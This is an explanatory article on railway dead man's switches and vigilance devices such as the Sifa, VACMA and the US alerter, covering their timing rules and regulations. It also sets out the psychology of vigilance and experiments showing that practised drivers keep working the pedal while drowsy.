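# Dead man's switches, vigilance devices and operators who acknowledge them without attention

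## How a machine checks that its operator is still there

A dead man's switch is a control that an operator must hold in position to keep a machine running. A vigilance device requires a fresh action at intervals, usually pressing or releasing a pedal or button, and brakes the train if the operator doesn't respond. Railways use both, often combined in one pedal, because a driver who faints, dies or falls asleep leaves a train of several hundred tonnes running with nobody in control. Ships' bridges and partly automated cars have similar checks, and some software now waits for a person to click "approve" before it acts.

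All of these devices register a movement of a hand or foot, which their designers take as a sign that somebody is in charge. But since the 1970s researchers have gathered evidence that practised drivers can keep answering a vigilance device while they are drowsy, in brief spells of light sleep, or thinking about something else. How easily this can happen with a given device depends a good deal on details such as which movements count, how long the timer runs, and whether the operator can act before any warning comes.

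### The held control

A steam locomotive needed a fireman as well as a driver, and the fireman could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and underground trains had no fire to tend, so one person could work alone in the cab, and interest in dead man's controls grew with that practice in the early twentieth century. Main-line railways kept two people on electric and diesel locomotives for decades longer, although one could have driven them. Some railway companies saw the need for a monitoring device only when they introduced one-man service on powerful modern locomotives, as Peter, Fuchs and colleagues noted in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983). Most countries have since switched to single drivers, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2017) in *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains Based on Driver*. Even when the device works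 and stops one of these trains, there is no second driver on board to take it further.

In the usual handle version, a spring pushes the power controller up and the driver's palm holds it down, which closes a switch inside the housing. If the palm lifts, the switch opens, traction power cuts out and the brakes come on. A pedal works the same way with the foot. *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies* (Aboukhalil, 2006) describes a pedal that sounds a whistle as soon as the engineer (the North American word for the driver) lifts the foot. After seven more seconds without pressure, the engine drops to idle and then the brakes apply fully. The engineer cannot cancel this automatic braking, which is called a penalty brake.

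Held controls are also common outside railways. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States since 1982 has one, and the blades must stop within three seconds of the user letting go. A technician working close to an industrial robot often holds a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician either lets go or clenches the switch in alarm.

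On a train, though, the driver sits and works for hours. Constant pressure on a pedal tires the leg, which according to Aboukhalil made the pedal unpopular with engineers, and a brick can hold it down for them. Peter and colleagues observed that the traditional handle would accept "a man, a dead body, or any object of sufficient weight". A slumped driver is less likely to keep a pedal engaged if it has to stay at mid-travel, like the robot switch, because a dead weight tends to push it right through. A driver with an aching leg and time to experiment can still find a way to wedge it. Vigilance devices therefore require the driver to let go and press again at the right moment, which neither a brick nor a body can do.

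### Hold, release, hold again: the Sifa cycle

The German device is the Sifa, short for Sicherheitsfahrschaltung, roughly "safety driving circuit". Most of the laboratory experiments on drowsy operation used it. Peter and colleagues describe the timing cycle that the German Federal Railway used in 1983. The driver can operate the Sifa with a foot pedal or any of several levers and buttons around the cab.

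- At 0 seconds the driver presses the pedal and a timer starts. For the next 30 seconds the driver can simply keep it down.
- At 30 seconds a lamp lights.
- At 32.5 seconds a horn joins it.
- At 35 seconds, if the driver has still not released the pedal, the train brakes to a stop.

The operator restarts the cycle by releasing the pedal and pressing it again before the 35 seconds are up. If the pedal stays up for more than 5 seconds, the emergency brake comes on.

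The two timers cover different failures. The 5-second limit works like the old dead man's switch but allows a brief release, and it detects a driver who has left the seat or fallen from it. The 35-second limit detects a control held down by a brick or a slumped body.

The driver does not have to wait for the lamp before releasing the pedal. A release after 12 seconds resets the timer just as a release in answer to the horn does, and a driver who works the pedal every 15 seconds or so never sees or hears a warning. In normal running, then, drivers mostly work the pedal in a regular rhythm rather than in response to warnings. Peter and colleagues pointed out that the Sifa's signals also differ from those in psychologists' tests of vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare and unpredictable events. Those tests use faint signals at irregular moments, while the Sifa's signals come at a fixed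 time, and nobody who is awake could miss the horn.

### The French and Chinese versions

France uses a pedal with the same two-sided logic but different timings, called VACMA (Veille Automatique à Contrôle de Maintien d'Appui, or automatic vigilance control with a check on held pressure). *Dispositif de contrôle de l'état de veille du conducteur* (2013), a technical recommendation from EPSF, the French public body for railway safety, allows the driver to hold the control for up to 55 seconds. Then a sound starts, and 5 seconds later the traction cuts out and the emergency brake comes on. The driver may let go for up to 2.5 seconds before a different sound starts, and the brake follows after another 2.5 seconds. The two sounds have to differ so that the driver knows whether to press or release. Each of these times may vary by 15 per cent either way, so a compliant device could take 69 seconds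 to brake if a dead weight held the pedal down.

The French document also counts the use of ordinary driving controls as an action. Besides the device's own pedal and buttons, it provides for contacts on the traction and brake handles, the horn and the buttons for acknowledging signals, among others. On some trains, touch-sensitive electronic keys had replaced mechanical ones, and an accidental brush of the hand could produce very short pulses that led to faults and unwarranted emergency braking. EPSF's remedy is to match a key's sensitivity to a deliberate action by the driver. This is sensible, but a key can only detect whether a touch is firm and long enough, not whether the driver meant it.

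If the train has a radio link to the ground, the VACMA also triggers a radio alarm to the line's controller within 30 seconds of the train stopping, unless the driver cancels it in that time. A driver who does not cancel it has failed to respond to the warning sound, the emergency stop and half a minute at a standstill, which is much stronger evidence that something is wrong than one late press.

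In the traditional Chinese system, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the driver must press a pedal at least once every 30 seconds. Otherwise an alarm sounds, and the train brakes if the driver still hasn't pressed the pedal 7 seconds later. Zhang and colleagues mention no requirement to hold the pedal between presses. If the system only detects presses, it brakes the train 37 seconds after the last one, whether the driver is dozing in the seat or has fallen to the floor.

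These times look short until one converts them into track. At 160 km/h a train covers a little over 44 metres every second.

| Device | Longest time from last action to braking | Distance at 160 km/h | Time to braking if the driver lets go | Distance at 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sifa | 35 s | about 1,560 m | 5 s | about 220 m |
| VACMA | 60 s | about 2,670 m | 5 s | about 220 m |
| Chinese pedal | 37 s | about 1,640 m | no separate limit described | – |

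These distances exclude the distance the train needs to stop once the brakes come on. They are also worst cases, which assume that the driver collapses just after resetting the timer with a foot still on the pedal. If a Sifa driver collapses 20 seconds into the cycle, the train runs for another 15 seconds, or about 670 metres, before the brakes come on. Even so, the difference between 220 metres and a kilometre and a half is large, and it arises because the devices react faster to a driver who goes limp and falls away from the controls than to one whose body stays in place.

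A shorter timer would cut the long distances but require more presses. With a limit of 35 seconds, a driver already has to release the pedal more than 100 times an hour, or over 800 times in eight hours of driving. On nearly all of those occasions nothing is wrong. GART (2017), the association of French public transport authorities, reported that vigilance devices on trams had set off many emergency brakings while the driver was present and conscious. Some of these drivers were under-alert, but others forgot the device because traffic in busy streets took up all their attention. The braking made passengers fall over inside the tram when there was no immediate danger outside it. A missed response is therefore weak evidence that a tram driver has collapsed, and shortening the timer to catch real collapses sooner would probably cause more of these falls.

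### The American alerter

Aboukhalil describes how North American railways took a different approach, mostly because engineers found an early device annoying. It was a plain timer with a button on the panel. The timer had to be short to leave room for braking, so its light flashed constantly. Manufacturers then looked for signs of life that the engineer would give anyway. One early system used a copper mesh antenna in the seat to detect the engineer's movements as changes in inductance. Any movement reset a 20-second timer. If the engineer didn't move in that time, the system gave a warning and, roughly 10 seconds later, applied the penalty brake.

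The design that lasted, called the alerter, puts switches on the driving controls. An engineer who has just moved the throttle has already shown whatever pressing the button would show, so the alerter doesn't require a press as well. The warning begins only when the engineer has touched nothing for a full interval, and pressing the button silences it.

The other improvement was to tie the interval to speed. In the Train Sentry II and III, two models of a widely used alerter that Aboukhalil takes as typical of the class, the rule is

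T = K / v

where T is the interval in seconds, v is the speed in miles per hour and K is a constant that the designer picks. To see what K does, multiply the interval by the speed. A train at v miles per hour covers v × T / 3,600 miles in T seconds, since an hour has 3,600 seconds. Put K / v in place of T and the speed drops out, leaving K / 3,600 miles. With K = 3,600 the engineer therefore has to show one sign of activity per mile, however fast the train is going. At 60 mph the interval is 60 seconds and at 90 mph it is 40.

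The formula would give a slow train far too long an interval (six minutes at 10 mph), so the interval stays at 120 seconds at or below a threshold speed. The threshold is usually 30 mph, the speed at which the formula also gives 120 seconds.

A Sifa limits how long a train may run without a sign from its driver, so the distance covered in that time grows with speed. The alerter allows a fixed distance instead, and its interval in seconds is 3,600 divided by the speed in mph. At 100 mph (160 km/h) that is 36 seconds, almost the same as the Sifa's limit. At 50 mph the alerter allows 72 seconds before its first warning, about twice as long as the Sifa waits before stopping the train.

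The figure of 3,600 applies to one product, and American law sets a stricter one. The federal rule on alerters, 49 CFR 229.140, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in mph, plus or minus 10 seconds. This requires a sign of activity about every two thirds of a mile, or every 40 seconds at 60 mph. Below 20 mph the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) originally applied the formula at every speed, but the Association of American Railroads objected that this allowed a slow train far more than 120 seconds. In December 2012 the agency agreed to change the rule for speeds below 20 mph, but it rejected the association's request to allow more frequent warnings than the formula gives at higher speeds.

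Six movements have to reset the timer under the rule, and at least three of the six must be working at any time:

- moving the throttle
- moving the dynamic brake control, which slows the train through its traction motors
- sounding the horn
- ringing the bell
- moving the automatic brake valve, which works the brakes along the whole train
- pressing down the handle of the independent brake, which releases the locomotive's own brakes

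The actions that reset the timer differ a good deal in what they reveal about attention. An engineer who eases the throttle before a hill has probably been following the route, which is better evidence of attention than any number of presses on a button that only resets the timer. Sounding the horn at a familiar crossing may reveal very little, especially about whether the engineer has noticed the next signal. Either action resets the timer. On a long level stretch where the controls need no adjustment, which is where one would most expect an engineer to grow drowsy, these signs disappear and only the button remains. Even the button can be defeated. Aboukhalil learned from a colleague that hanging a set of keys on the reset switch works on certain types.

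### What the rules require now

Since January 2017, every locomotive in the United States that leads a train at more than 25 mph has needed a working alerter. The requirement followed a series of freight collisions. On locomotives new since June 2013, a light must show at least 5 seconds before the alarm sounds. Before a train leaves its first terminal, someone must let the timer run out and check that the penalty brake comes on. Passenger trains fall under a separate rule (also on FindLaw), which accepts a dead man's control on older equipment and lets each railway choose the timing, provided that it considers top speed and the signal system and documents its reasons. In the European Union, point 4.2.9.3.1 of the regulation on locomotives and passenger trains (EUR-Lex, 2025, consolidated version) covers the "Driver's activity control function" (heading as given by OTIF, 2026). That point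 leaves a time as a variable, X, to which EPSF links the VACMA's release limit of 5 seconds. French law requires every cab except those of shunting engines to have a device that stops the train if the driver fails. The VACMA is one accepted way to comply, and training slides from the Ministère de l'Écologie (2025) still present it as serving that purpose.

### What a response might prove

Official descriptions have often credited these devices with much more than stopping the train if the driver fails. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote in 2012 that an alerter is meant to verify that the engineer "remains vigilant and capable" of the tasks of driving. According to Peter and colleagues, the German Federal Railway regarded correct operation of the Sifa as a guarantee that the driver was fit for service, which included being alert. Peter and colleagues agreed that the Sifa checked for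 a driver who was present and ready to make simple movements, but they doubted that a paced movement of the foot could show lasting attention.

Engineering standards do not settle the disagreement. EPSF lists "wrongly detecting the active presence of a driver" among the events designers must guard against, and wants its probability below one in a million per hour of operation. But designers demonstrate this with component failure rates and fault trees, so the figure covers faults such as a stuck contact or a bad relay. A dozing driver who releases a working pedal on time does not count towards it, because no equipment has failed.

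When people call a driver "vigilant", they conflate at least five claims, each of which requires stronger evidence than the one before.

1. **Presence.** Somebody is at the controls. A held pedal is meant to show this much, and a brick is enough to prove it wrong.
2. **Ability to move.** The person can lift a foot and put it down again. The Sifa and the VACMA added a test of this, and short of tampering or a fault they test it well.
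3. **Wakefulness.** The person is not asleep. This seems to follow from the ability to move, since most people would assume that a sleeper cannot work a pedal to a timetable. It is a factual assumption, however, and researchers can check it by recording brain activity while somebody operates the device.
4. **Attention to the task.** The person is awake and occupied with the line ahead, rather than with a quarrel at home. Nothing in the Sifa cycle depends on the line ahead. The right response is the same at a green signal, at a red one and in open country, so a driver can produce it without looking out of the window.
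5. **Understanding of the situation.** The person has grasped what the signals, the speed and the weight of the train call for in the next minute or two. Attention does not guarantee this, because people misread things that they are looking straight at. A driver who has seen a red signal and taken it for the one on the neighbouring track will release the pedal as punctually as ever.

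## Theory: why a correct response can come without attention

People often say that a dozing driver who still presses on time has habituated to the device, but they may be describing any of at least three different processes. Observers who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. People and animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus that never matters. And anyone who has practised an action for long enough can perform it correctly while thinking about something else. Because a vigilance device detects missing responses, it has some chance of catching a response that fades, but almost none of catching a practised response that continues after the driver's attention has gone.

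### Missing rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his main experiment in 1948. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white face, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it.

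Warm (1993) reports in *Vigilance and Target Detection* that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. A half-hour break restored it fully. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging the observer to try harder, also restored it fully for a while, although waiting for the call had made performance worse overall. Psychologists call the decline the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in a wide range of monitoring tasks.

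Researchers still disagree about what declines in the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe three possibilities. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or they may stop attending because they have looked away, fallen asleep or begun to daydream. These are hard to separate. Observers who have stopped attending and observers who have grown cautious both report fewer real signals and fewer imaginary ones. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reviewed recent analyses that mostly point to caution and lapses of attention, with weaker support for a loss of sensitivity.

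### Ignoring what never matters

Researchers who study learning use "habituation" more narrowly. In the standard definition, from Rankin and colleagues (2009) and given in *Habituation to pain*, a response declines because the stimulus is repetitive, not because the senses or muscles are tired. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes it as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up most of what reaches the senses at any moment. According to *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, the response partly recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, and a weak stimulus loses its effect faster than a strong one.

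Drivers are unlikely to habituate to a Sifa horn in this way, because it is loud and always relevant: ignoring it stops the train. They may well startle less at the hundredth horn than at the first, but they still have to move their foot. If habituation went so far that a driver stopped responding, the device would apply the brakes, as designed.

### Acting without attention

In the 1983 FA Cup final, a Brighton defender let a Manchester United player past him to score, then raised his arms in celebration with the scorer. He realised his mistake only when his arms were fully up. In *The absent mind*, Manly, Robertson and colleagues (1999) use the incident to introduce a distinction psychologists have drawn for more than a century, between actions that need deliberate control and actions that familiar circumstances can trigger. On this account, people need deliberate control to do something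 new or to hold back a routine action when it would be wrong. Otherwise the routine runs well enough without it, even in something as complicated as driving a car.

Automatic actions also seem to escape the vigilance decrement. Warm describes an experiment in which Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task automatically. Performance on that task stayed level throughout the session, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate control declined as usual.

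Train drivers get far more practice than that, releasing the pedal several hundred times in the first shift alone. Drivers told Peter and colleagues that they worked the Sifa "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it had become second nature within months. If working the pedal becomes automatic like Fisk and Schneider's task, we would expect a steady record of releases through the night even from a driver who stopped paying attention hours ago, just as we would from an attentive one.

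### Why the Sifa is not a vigilance test

Peter and colleagues objected that the Sifa's signals are too regular and too obvious to test vigilance, and research on vigilance tasks supports this objection. Warm reports that people detect regular signals faster and more accurately than irregular ones, and that they detect stronger signals more often and more steadily over time. When events come at predictable times, observers can also rest in between and look up only when the next one is due. Their performance got worse when experimenters removed this opportunity by making the timing irregular. A Sifa driver can rest in the same way in every cycle until the lamp lights.

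Klein and Feltmate's three explanations for missed signals also seem to apply differently in the cab. A driver can hardly fail to tell an 85-decibel horn from silence, and has no reason to be cautious about responding, since an unnecessary release has no penalty. Unless the driver has collapsed or has their hands full, the remaining explanation is a lapse of attention, which must last longer than the 5 seconds between the lamp coming on and the brake applying.

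Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance from arousal vigilance. Executive vigilance is the ability to keep judging whether a rare critical event has occurred, as in Mackworth's clock test. Arousal vigilance is the ability to keep reacting quickly to a signal that always calls for the same response, which becomes largely automatic once learned. In the usual test of arousal vigilance, a counter appears on a screen at irregular intervals and the person presses a button to stop it. Over time the presses slow and become more variable. Researchers commonly count any press slower than half a second as a lapse. The Sifa allows ten times as long, so a driver's reactions could deteriorate badly before the device registered anything. A driver who releases the pedal before the lamp lights isn't reacting to a signal.

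The features that make the Sifa easy to answer also make the response easy to learn. The horn and the emergency stop are unpleasant, and the driver can prevent them with a release at the right moment. Psychologists call learning such a response avoidance learning. The response can persist without further exposure to the unpleasant event, because it keeps the event from happening. The interval is always the same, so the driver can also learn its length.

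Peter and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, in which the driver's nervous system becomes conditioned to a brief arousal in time with the Sifa cycle. The arousal would last long enough for the driver to work the pedal, and then alertness would sink again. This rhythm would interrupt periods of low vigilance without preventing them, and the researchers' sample brain recordings fitted the idea.

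This is not quite the same as an automatic action. If they are right, a drowsy driver wakes up a little for each release, and the release is evidence of momentary arousal. But a microsleep, a brief and often unnoticed episode of sleep, can last up to 15 seconds. It can begin and end between two punctual releases, while the train runs on for hundreds of metres. The driver can miss a signal during that gap, with or without a moment of wakefulness at each release.

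### Does attention drift away or wear out?

Practice explains how a driver can work the pedal without attention, but not why attention lapses. Psychologists have argued about that since the late 1990s. One view is that the monotony of watching leads people into mindlessness, in which they withdraw effort and carry on by routine. The other is that sustained watching is hard work, and people fail because it uses up a limited capacity.

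Manly and colleagues argued for mindlessness using a test that reverses Mackworth's procedure. A screen showed 225 digits from 1 to 9, one every 1.15 seconds, over 4.3 minutes. People had to press a key for every digit except 3. Pressing in time with the display was therefore correct for 200 of the digits, and the 25 threes tested whether people were still paying attention. The researchers compared 15 people who reported many absent-minded slips in everyday life with 15 who reported few. The absent-minded group wrongly pressed for an average of 8.27 threes, and the other group for 4.60.

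To test whether the absent-minded group found it harder to hold back a press, the researchers made half of the digits targets and split the task into runs of ten with rests between them. Average errors on the 25 scored targets fell to 2.0 in one group and 1.73 in the other, which is no real difference. People in both groups could withhold a press when the task gave them frequent reminders. Further experiments pointed to the rarity of the targets as the main cause, while rests every 45 digits made no significant difference.

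The ordinary presses in this test said little about attention. In the follow-up experiments people seldom missed a press, and average pressing speed didn't distinguish the absent-minded group from the other. Presses even tended to be slightly faster just before an error (348 milliseconds, against 366 before a correctly withheld press), so a quick press was, if anything, a sign of inattention. A Sifa release resembles these ordinary presses, because the device has no equivalent of the 3, when the habitual action is wrong and only an attentive driver would know it.

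In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the theory by asking people how the work felt. Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. An image of a part appeared every 3 seconds, and one in 20 was faulty, with one of its dots slightly out of place. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part, as in an ordinary vigilance test. The others pressed for each good part and held back for the faulty ones, as in Manly's test. If constant pressing makes people mindless, the second group should have found the job less demanding.

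Both groups rated their mental workload almost identically, near the top of the scale and far above the rating other students gave to sorting cards. Both reported distress, and both worried more about their performance at the end than at the beginning. Detection fell over the 50 minutes in both groups, though less in the group that pressed for good parts. That group also failed to press for nearly 16 per cent of the good parts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were pressing automatically.

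The experiment is good evidence that watching for faults is unpleasant and tiring, but it is less convincing as a refutation of mindlessness. Only 16 students in each group rated workload, and another 16 answered the stress questionnaire. They did so at the end, and a person who has to keep bringing a wandering mind back to the task might well call the experience demanding. Both groups also scored well below the norm on task engagement, which covers alertness, motivation and concentration, as a defender of mindlessness would expect. Judging the position of a dot every 3 seconds is also harder to do by rhythm than recognising a digit every 1.15 seconds, and pressing a pedal that requires no judgement is easier to do by rhythm than either.

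A later experiment suggests that the two sides were partly discussing different failures. Buckley, Helton and colleagues (2016), in *Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks*, gave 23 rested adults three half-hour tasks in which they stopped a counter as soon as it appeared, followed a moving disc with a joystick, or did both together. People had far more lapses, or slow reactions, in the combined task than with the counter alone (a median of 15 each against 3), as the effort theory predicts. Microsleeps were more common in the joystick task, with about 50 against only 5 in the combined one. Two people accounted for 32 of them, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the direction makes sense because a dull task lets people fall asleep, while a busy one keeps them awake but overloads their attention.

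Making a vigilance device more demanding might keep a driver awake, but the extra work might also slow the driver's reactions to everything else.

Newer theories try to accommodate both sides. One theory reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues holds that mental capacity stays constant through a long watch, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and it drifts towards their own thoughts. Others treat the decline as an unconscious decision that something else would be a better use of the time. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the distraction and the drop in performance, which is hard to explain if people have simply run out of capacity. They conclude that no single theory accounts for all the results, and Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback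 and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, also note the lack of consensus after decades of research. The disagreement matters little for the pedal, because a driver can still move a foot whether their attention has drifted or is exhausted.

### How much one answer proves

A small calculation makes it possible to say how weak the evidence from a single acknowledgement is. The figures are illustrative and do not come from measurements of drivers. Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers are drowsy at a given moment, that alert drivers answer the device 99.9 per cent of the time, and that drowsy drivers answer it 97 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 drivers, this is what happens at the next acknowledgement:

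| | Answer | Miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy drivers | 4,850 | 150 | 5,000 |
| Alert drivers | 94,905 | 95 | 95,000 |
| All drivers | 99,755 | 245 | 100,000 |

Of the 99,755 drivers who answer, 4,850 are drowsy, or about 4.9 per cent. Among all drivers the figure is 5 per cent, so an answer barely lowers the chance that a driver is drowsy. Of the 245 who miss, 150 are drowsy, or about 61 per cent.

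The difference comes from two ratios. A drowsy driver is about 0.97 times as likely to answer as an alert one (0.97 / 0.999), so an answer barely changes the odds that the driver is drowsy. But a drowsy driver is 30 times as likely to miss (0.03 / 0.001). Multiplying the initial odds of drowsiness by the ratio for the driver's response gives the updated odds. If they start at 5 to 95, a miss raises them to 150 to 95.

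A miss is strong evidence of drowsiness only if alert drivers hardly ever miss. Alert but busy tram drivers might miss 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent, and a miss would then raise the chance of drowsiness to only about 14 per cent.

The same arithmetic explains why the device works so well for its original purpose. An unconscious driver can't release and press a pedal, so the ratio for an answer is zero, apart from faults and tampering. One press almost rules out a collapse up to that moment, but it is very weak evidence that the driver is alert.

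Drivers answer a hundred times an hour, and these weak pieces of evidence would add up if each answer were independent of the last, like separate tosses of a coin. Each answer would then multiply the odds that the driver was drowsy by 0.97, and after a hundred answers the chance of drowsiness would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

Habit breaks the independence, because whatever allowed the drowsy driver to give the first answer also produces the second and the fiftieth. Suppose that drowsy drivers fall into two groups. In 90 per cent of them the habit is intact, and they answer as reliably as alert drivers do, 99.9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 10 per cent the habit has begun to fail, and they answer only about 71 per cent of the time. The average for all drowsy drivers is still 97 per cent, so a single answer means exactly what it did before. A run of answers does not:

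| Answers in a row | Chance of drowsiness if answers are independent | Chance of drowsiness if habit produces most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The first ten answers rule out nearly all the drivers whose habit is failing. The drowsy drivers who remain answer just as alert drivers do, so further answers can't distinguish the two groups. The calculation also assumes that each driver's state doesn't change. Real drivers become drowsier during a shift, so an answer from half an hour ago is even weaker evidence that a driver is alert now.

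Of the 150 drowsy drivers who miss in the first table, all but four or five come from the small group whose habit is breaking down. On these assumptions, the device mainly detects failing habits and overlooks drowsy drivers whose habit is intact. Halving the interval between presses would double the number of answers in an hour, but the chance that a driver is drowsy after an unbroken run of answers would stay at 4.5 per cent.

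## Controlled experiments: operating the device while drowsy

In the 1970s, a group at the University of Marburg in West Germany began studying how often drowsy drivers respond to a vigilance device. Their experiments with the Sifa are still the most direct evidence available. The results support the suspicion that practised drivers can keep pressing the pedal through spells of light sleep, although the drivers woke slightly for each press.

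### From the road to the silent chamber

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977), the group's first report, described three lines of work in progress. The researchers studied how drivers operated the device on an electric locomotive, tested trained and untrained people on a simulated device in the laboratory, and had people operate a device while driving a car on a monotonous route. Early results suggested that locomotive drivers develop a rhythm of their own, which lets them operate the device correctly even when their vigilance is low.

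Peter and colleagues explained that they used a car instead of a locomotive because technical problems and a lack of support from the railway authorities had ruled out similar experiments on trains. People drove at night with electrodes on their heads and a simulated Sifa at their feet. Their brain recordings and blink lengths showed spells of low vigilance, and an experimenter and a built-in camera recorded a marked deterioration in their driving. They still operated the Sifa satisfactorily, even those with no training on it. This should worry railways, because the Sifa did not detect that the driving had got worse. Peter and colleagues did not give figures for this result, so it is hard to tell how bad the driving became or how many drivers it concerned.

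For a more controlled test, the group tried several laboratory set-ups on volunteers, on themselves and later on professional train drivers. They settled on a dark, silent chamber because people deprived of sights and sounds lose alertness quickly. Each session lasted 160 minutes. The researchers judged that a much shorter session would not make people drowsy enough and a much longer one would put too many of them under needless stress. The pedal and the 85-decibel horn were original Sifa parts, and a simulator reproduced the normal timing.

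Each session began with a decoy task in which participants had to tell apart video recordings where very little happened. This demanded close attention, which tired them while they got used to the pedal. After that, they only had to operate the Sifa with their eyes closed. Electrodes recorded their eye movements to check that their eyes stayed closed, since open eyes would have disturbed the brain recordings.

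The researchers deliberately left out any driving task. A pretend task would have lacked the seriousness of real driving, and they would not have known whether a person was putting effort into the driving or the pedal. They also needed people who were drowsy but still pressing the pedal, since those who stayed fully alert or fell too deeply asleep to press it would have revealed nothing about drowsy operation.

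### A small awakening before each press

The brain recording is an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. Someone who is awake and relaxed with closed eyes mostly produces alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles a second). As they become drowsy, the alpha waves fade and slower theta waves (roughly 3 to 7 cycles) replace them. Light sleep adds short bursts called sleep spindles (12 to 14 cycles). When something rouses the sleeper, fast beta waves (14 to 30 cycles) appear first, and then alpha waves return.

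One person's recording from the chamber showed a large share of theta activity and, in places, light sleep. The same person released the pedal at fairly regular intervals, far shorter than 20 seconds, and received no warnings.

The recordings of the few seconds around individual releases are more revealing. In one, the person was in light sleep, with clear spindles, when the 30 seconds ran out. The EEG didn't change for 2.5 seconds after the lamp came on, as expected with closed eyes, and the sleep pattern continued even after the horn started. Then beta waves appeared, followed by alpha waves, and the person released the pedal in time.

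In the other example, from the same person, there was no warning. Light sleep gave way to the same sequence of beta and then alpha activity, and the person released the pedal spontaneously. The arousal started shortly before the foot moved. In separate plots of the alpha and theta bands, alpha rose around each spontaneous release and peaked several seconds later. Between releases, vigilance often fell again for several seconds as alpha disappeared and theta returned.

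So it would be wrong to say that these people worked the Sifa in their sleep. They surfaced, pressed and sank again.

Peter and colleagues went further and wrote that vigilance in the chamber fell to levels at which an adequate reaction to anything unexpected was extremely unlikely. This is the most important claim for safety, but their set-up could not test it because nothing unexpected happened in the chamber. It is still a reasonable inference, since a person who sleeps through the first moments of an 85-decibel horn will presumably also miss a silent signal such as a red light. The experiment would have been stronger if they had added an occasional odd sound or flash between releases and counted how many people noticed.

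The arousals also have a simpler possible explanation than the conditioning the researchers proposed. People in light sleep wake briefly now and then anyway, and a driver might only have learned to press whenever that happens. Under either explanation, an arousal would come before nearly every press. Preparing to move a foot also changes the EEG somewhat, even in someone wide awake. The steady rhythm of the releases somewhat favours conditioning, since chance awakenings ought to be more irregular. A better test would be to lengthen the Sifa's interval for a practised driver and see whether the arousals kept to the old timing.

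The researchers said these recordings were samples and did not allow general conclusions. They had not yet examined the effect of training or the differences between individuals. They gave their conclusion about the Sifa in the subtitle of their second 1983 paper, "inefficiency of a paced secondary task as a vigilance monitor". The comparison relevant to training came seven years later.

### Train drivers against truck drivers

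Peter, Cassel and colleagues (1990) moved from sample recordings to group results in their two-part work, *Occupational performance of a paced secondary task under conditions of sensory deprivation*. Twelve experienced train drivers first operated the Sifa under extreme monotony. Although their EEGs showed massive drops in vigilance, all twelve operated the device without a major error.

This result alone doesn't show whether experience mattered, since perhaps anyone can rouse themselves every half minute to move a foot. The second part of the study therefore compared train drivers who knew the Sifa well with twelve truck drivers who had never been trained on it. Truck drivers were a sensible choice because they also spend long, dull hours alone at the controls, but have no vigilance pedal to operate.

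| | Train drivers (12) | Truck drivers (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached light sleep at least once | 9 | 4 |
| Drops in alertness | more frequent and more distinct | less frequent and less distinct |
| Horn warnings while slightly drowsy | more | fewer |
| Horn warnings relative to episodes of light sleep | fewer | more |
| Errors that would have stopped a train | 0 | 3 |

The fourth row matters most, because a low number of warnings per episode of light sleep means that the sleeper usually roused in time without help. The train drivers had significantly fewer than the truck drivers (P below 0.01, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the groups did not really differ). The train drivers were drowsier but performed better, as one would expect if years of using the Sifa teach people to operate it while half asleep.

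The third row makes the case more convincing. The truck drivers heard the horn less often than the train drivers while only slightly drowsy, but more often once theta waves appeared. If the train drivers had simply been more skilled or more conscientious, they should have done better throughout. Perhaps the truck drivers, who were new to the pedal, were still thinking about it during the early stages and had no habit to rely on later.

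These results also suggest that drowsy experts rarely miss a response. If the sessions lasted 160 minutes, as in the earlier work, each person had to release the pedal at least 274 times to avoid an emergency stop, or about 3,300 times for a group of twelve. If the train drivers were drowsy for only a tenth of those releases, and missed 3 per cent of that tenth, there should have been about ten emergency stops, but there were none. The truck drivers' three errors come to fewer than one in a thousand releases, so even novices responded correctly nearly all the time, which agrees with what happened in the car.

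### What the skill costs

The heart recordings suggest that even a practised response places demands on the body. For seven of the train drivers, the researchers calculated cross-correlations, which measure how closely two signals rise and fall together when one is shifted in time against the other. Pedal releases that interrupted light sleep were accompanied by a rise in heart rate. The rise was larger than lifting a foot could require, and it peaked after the driver had released the pedal.

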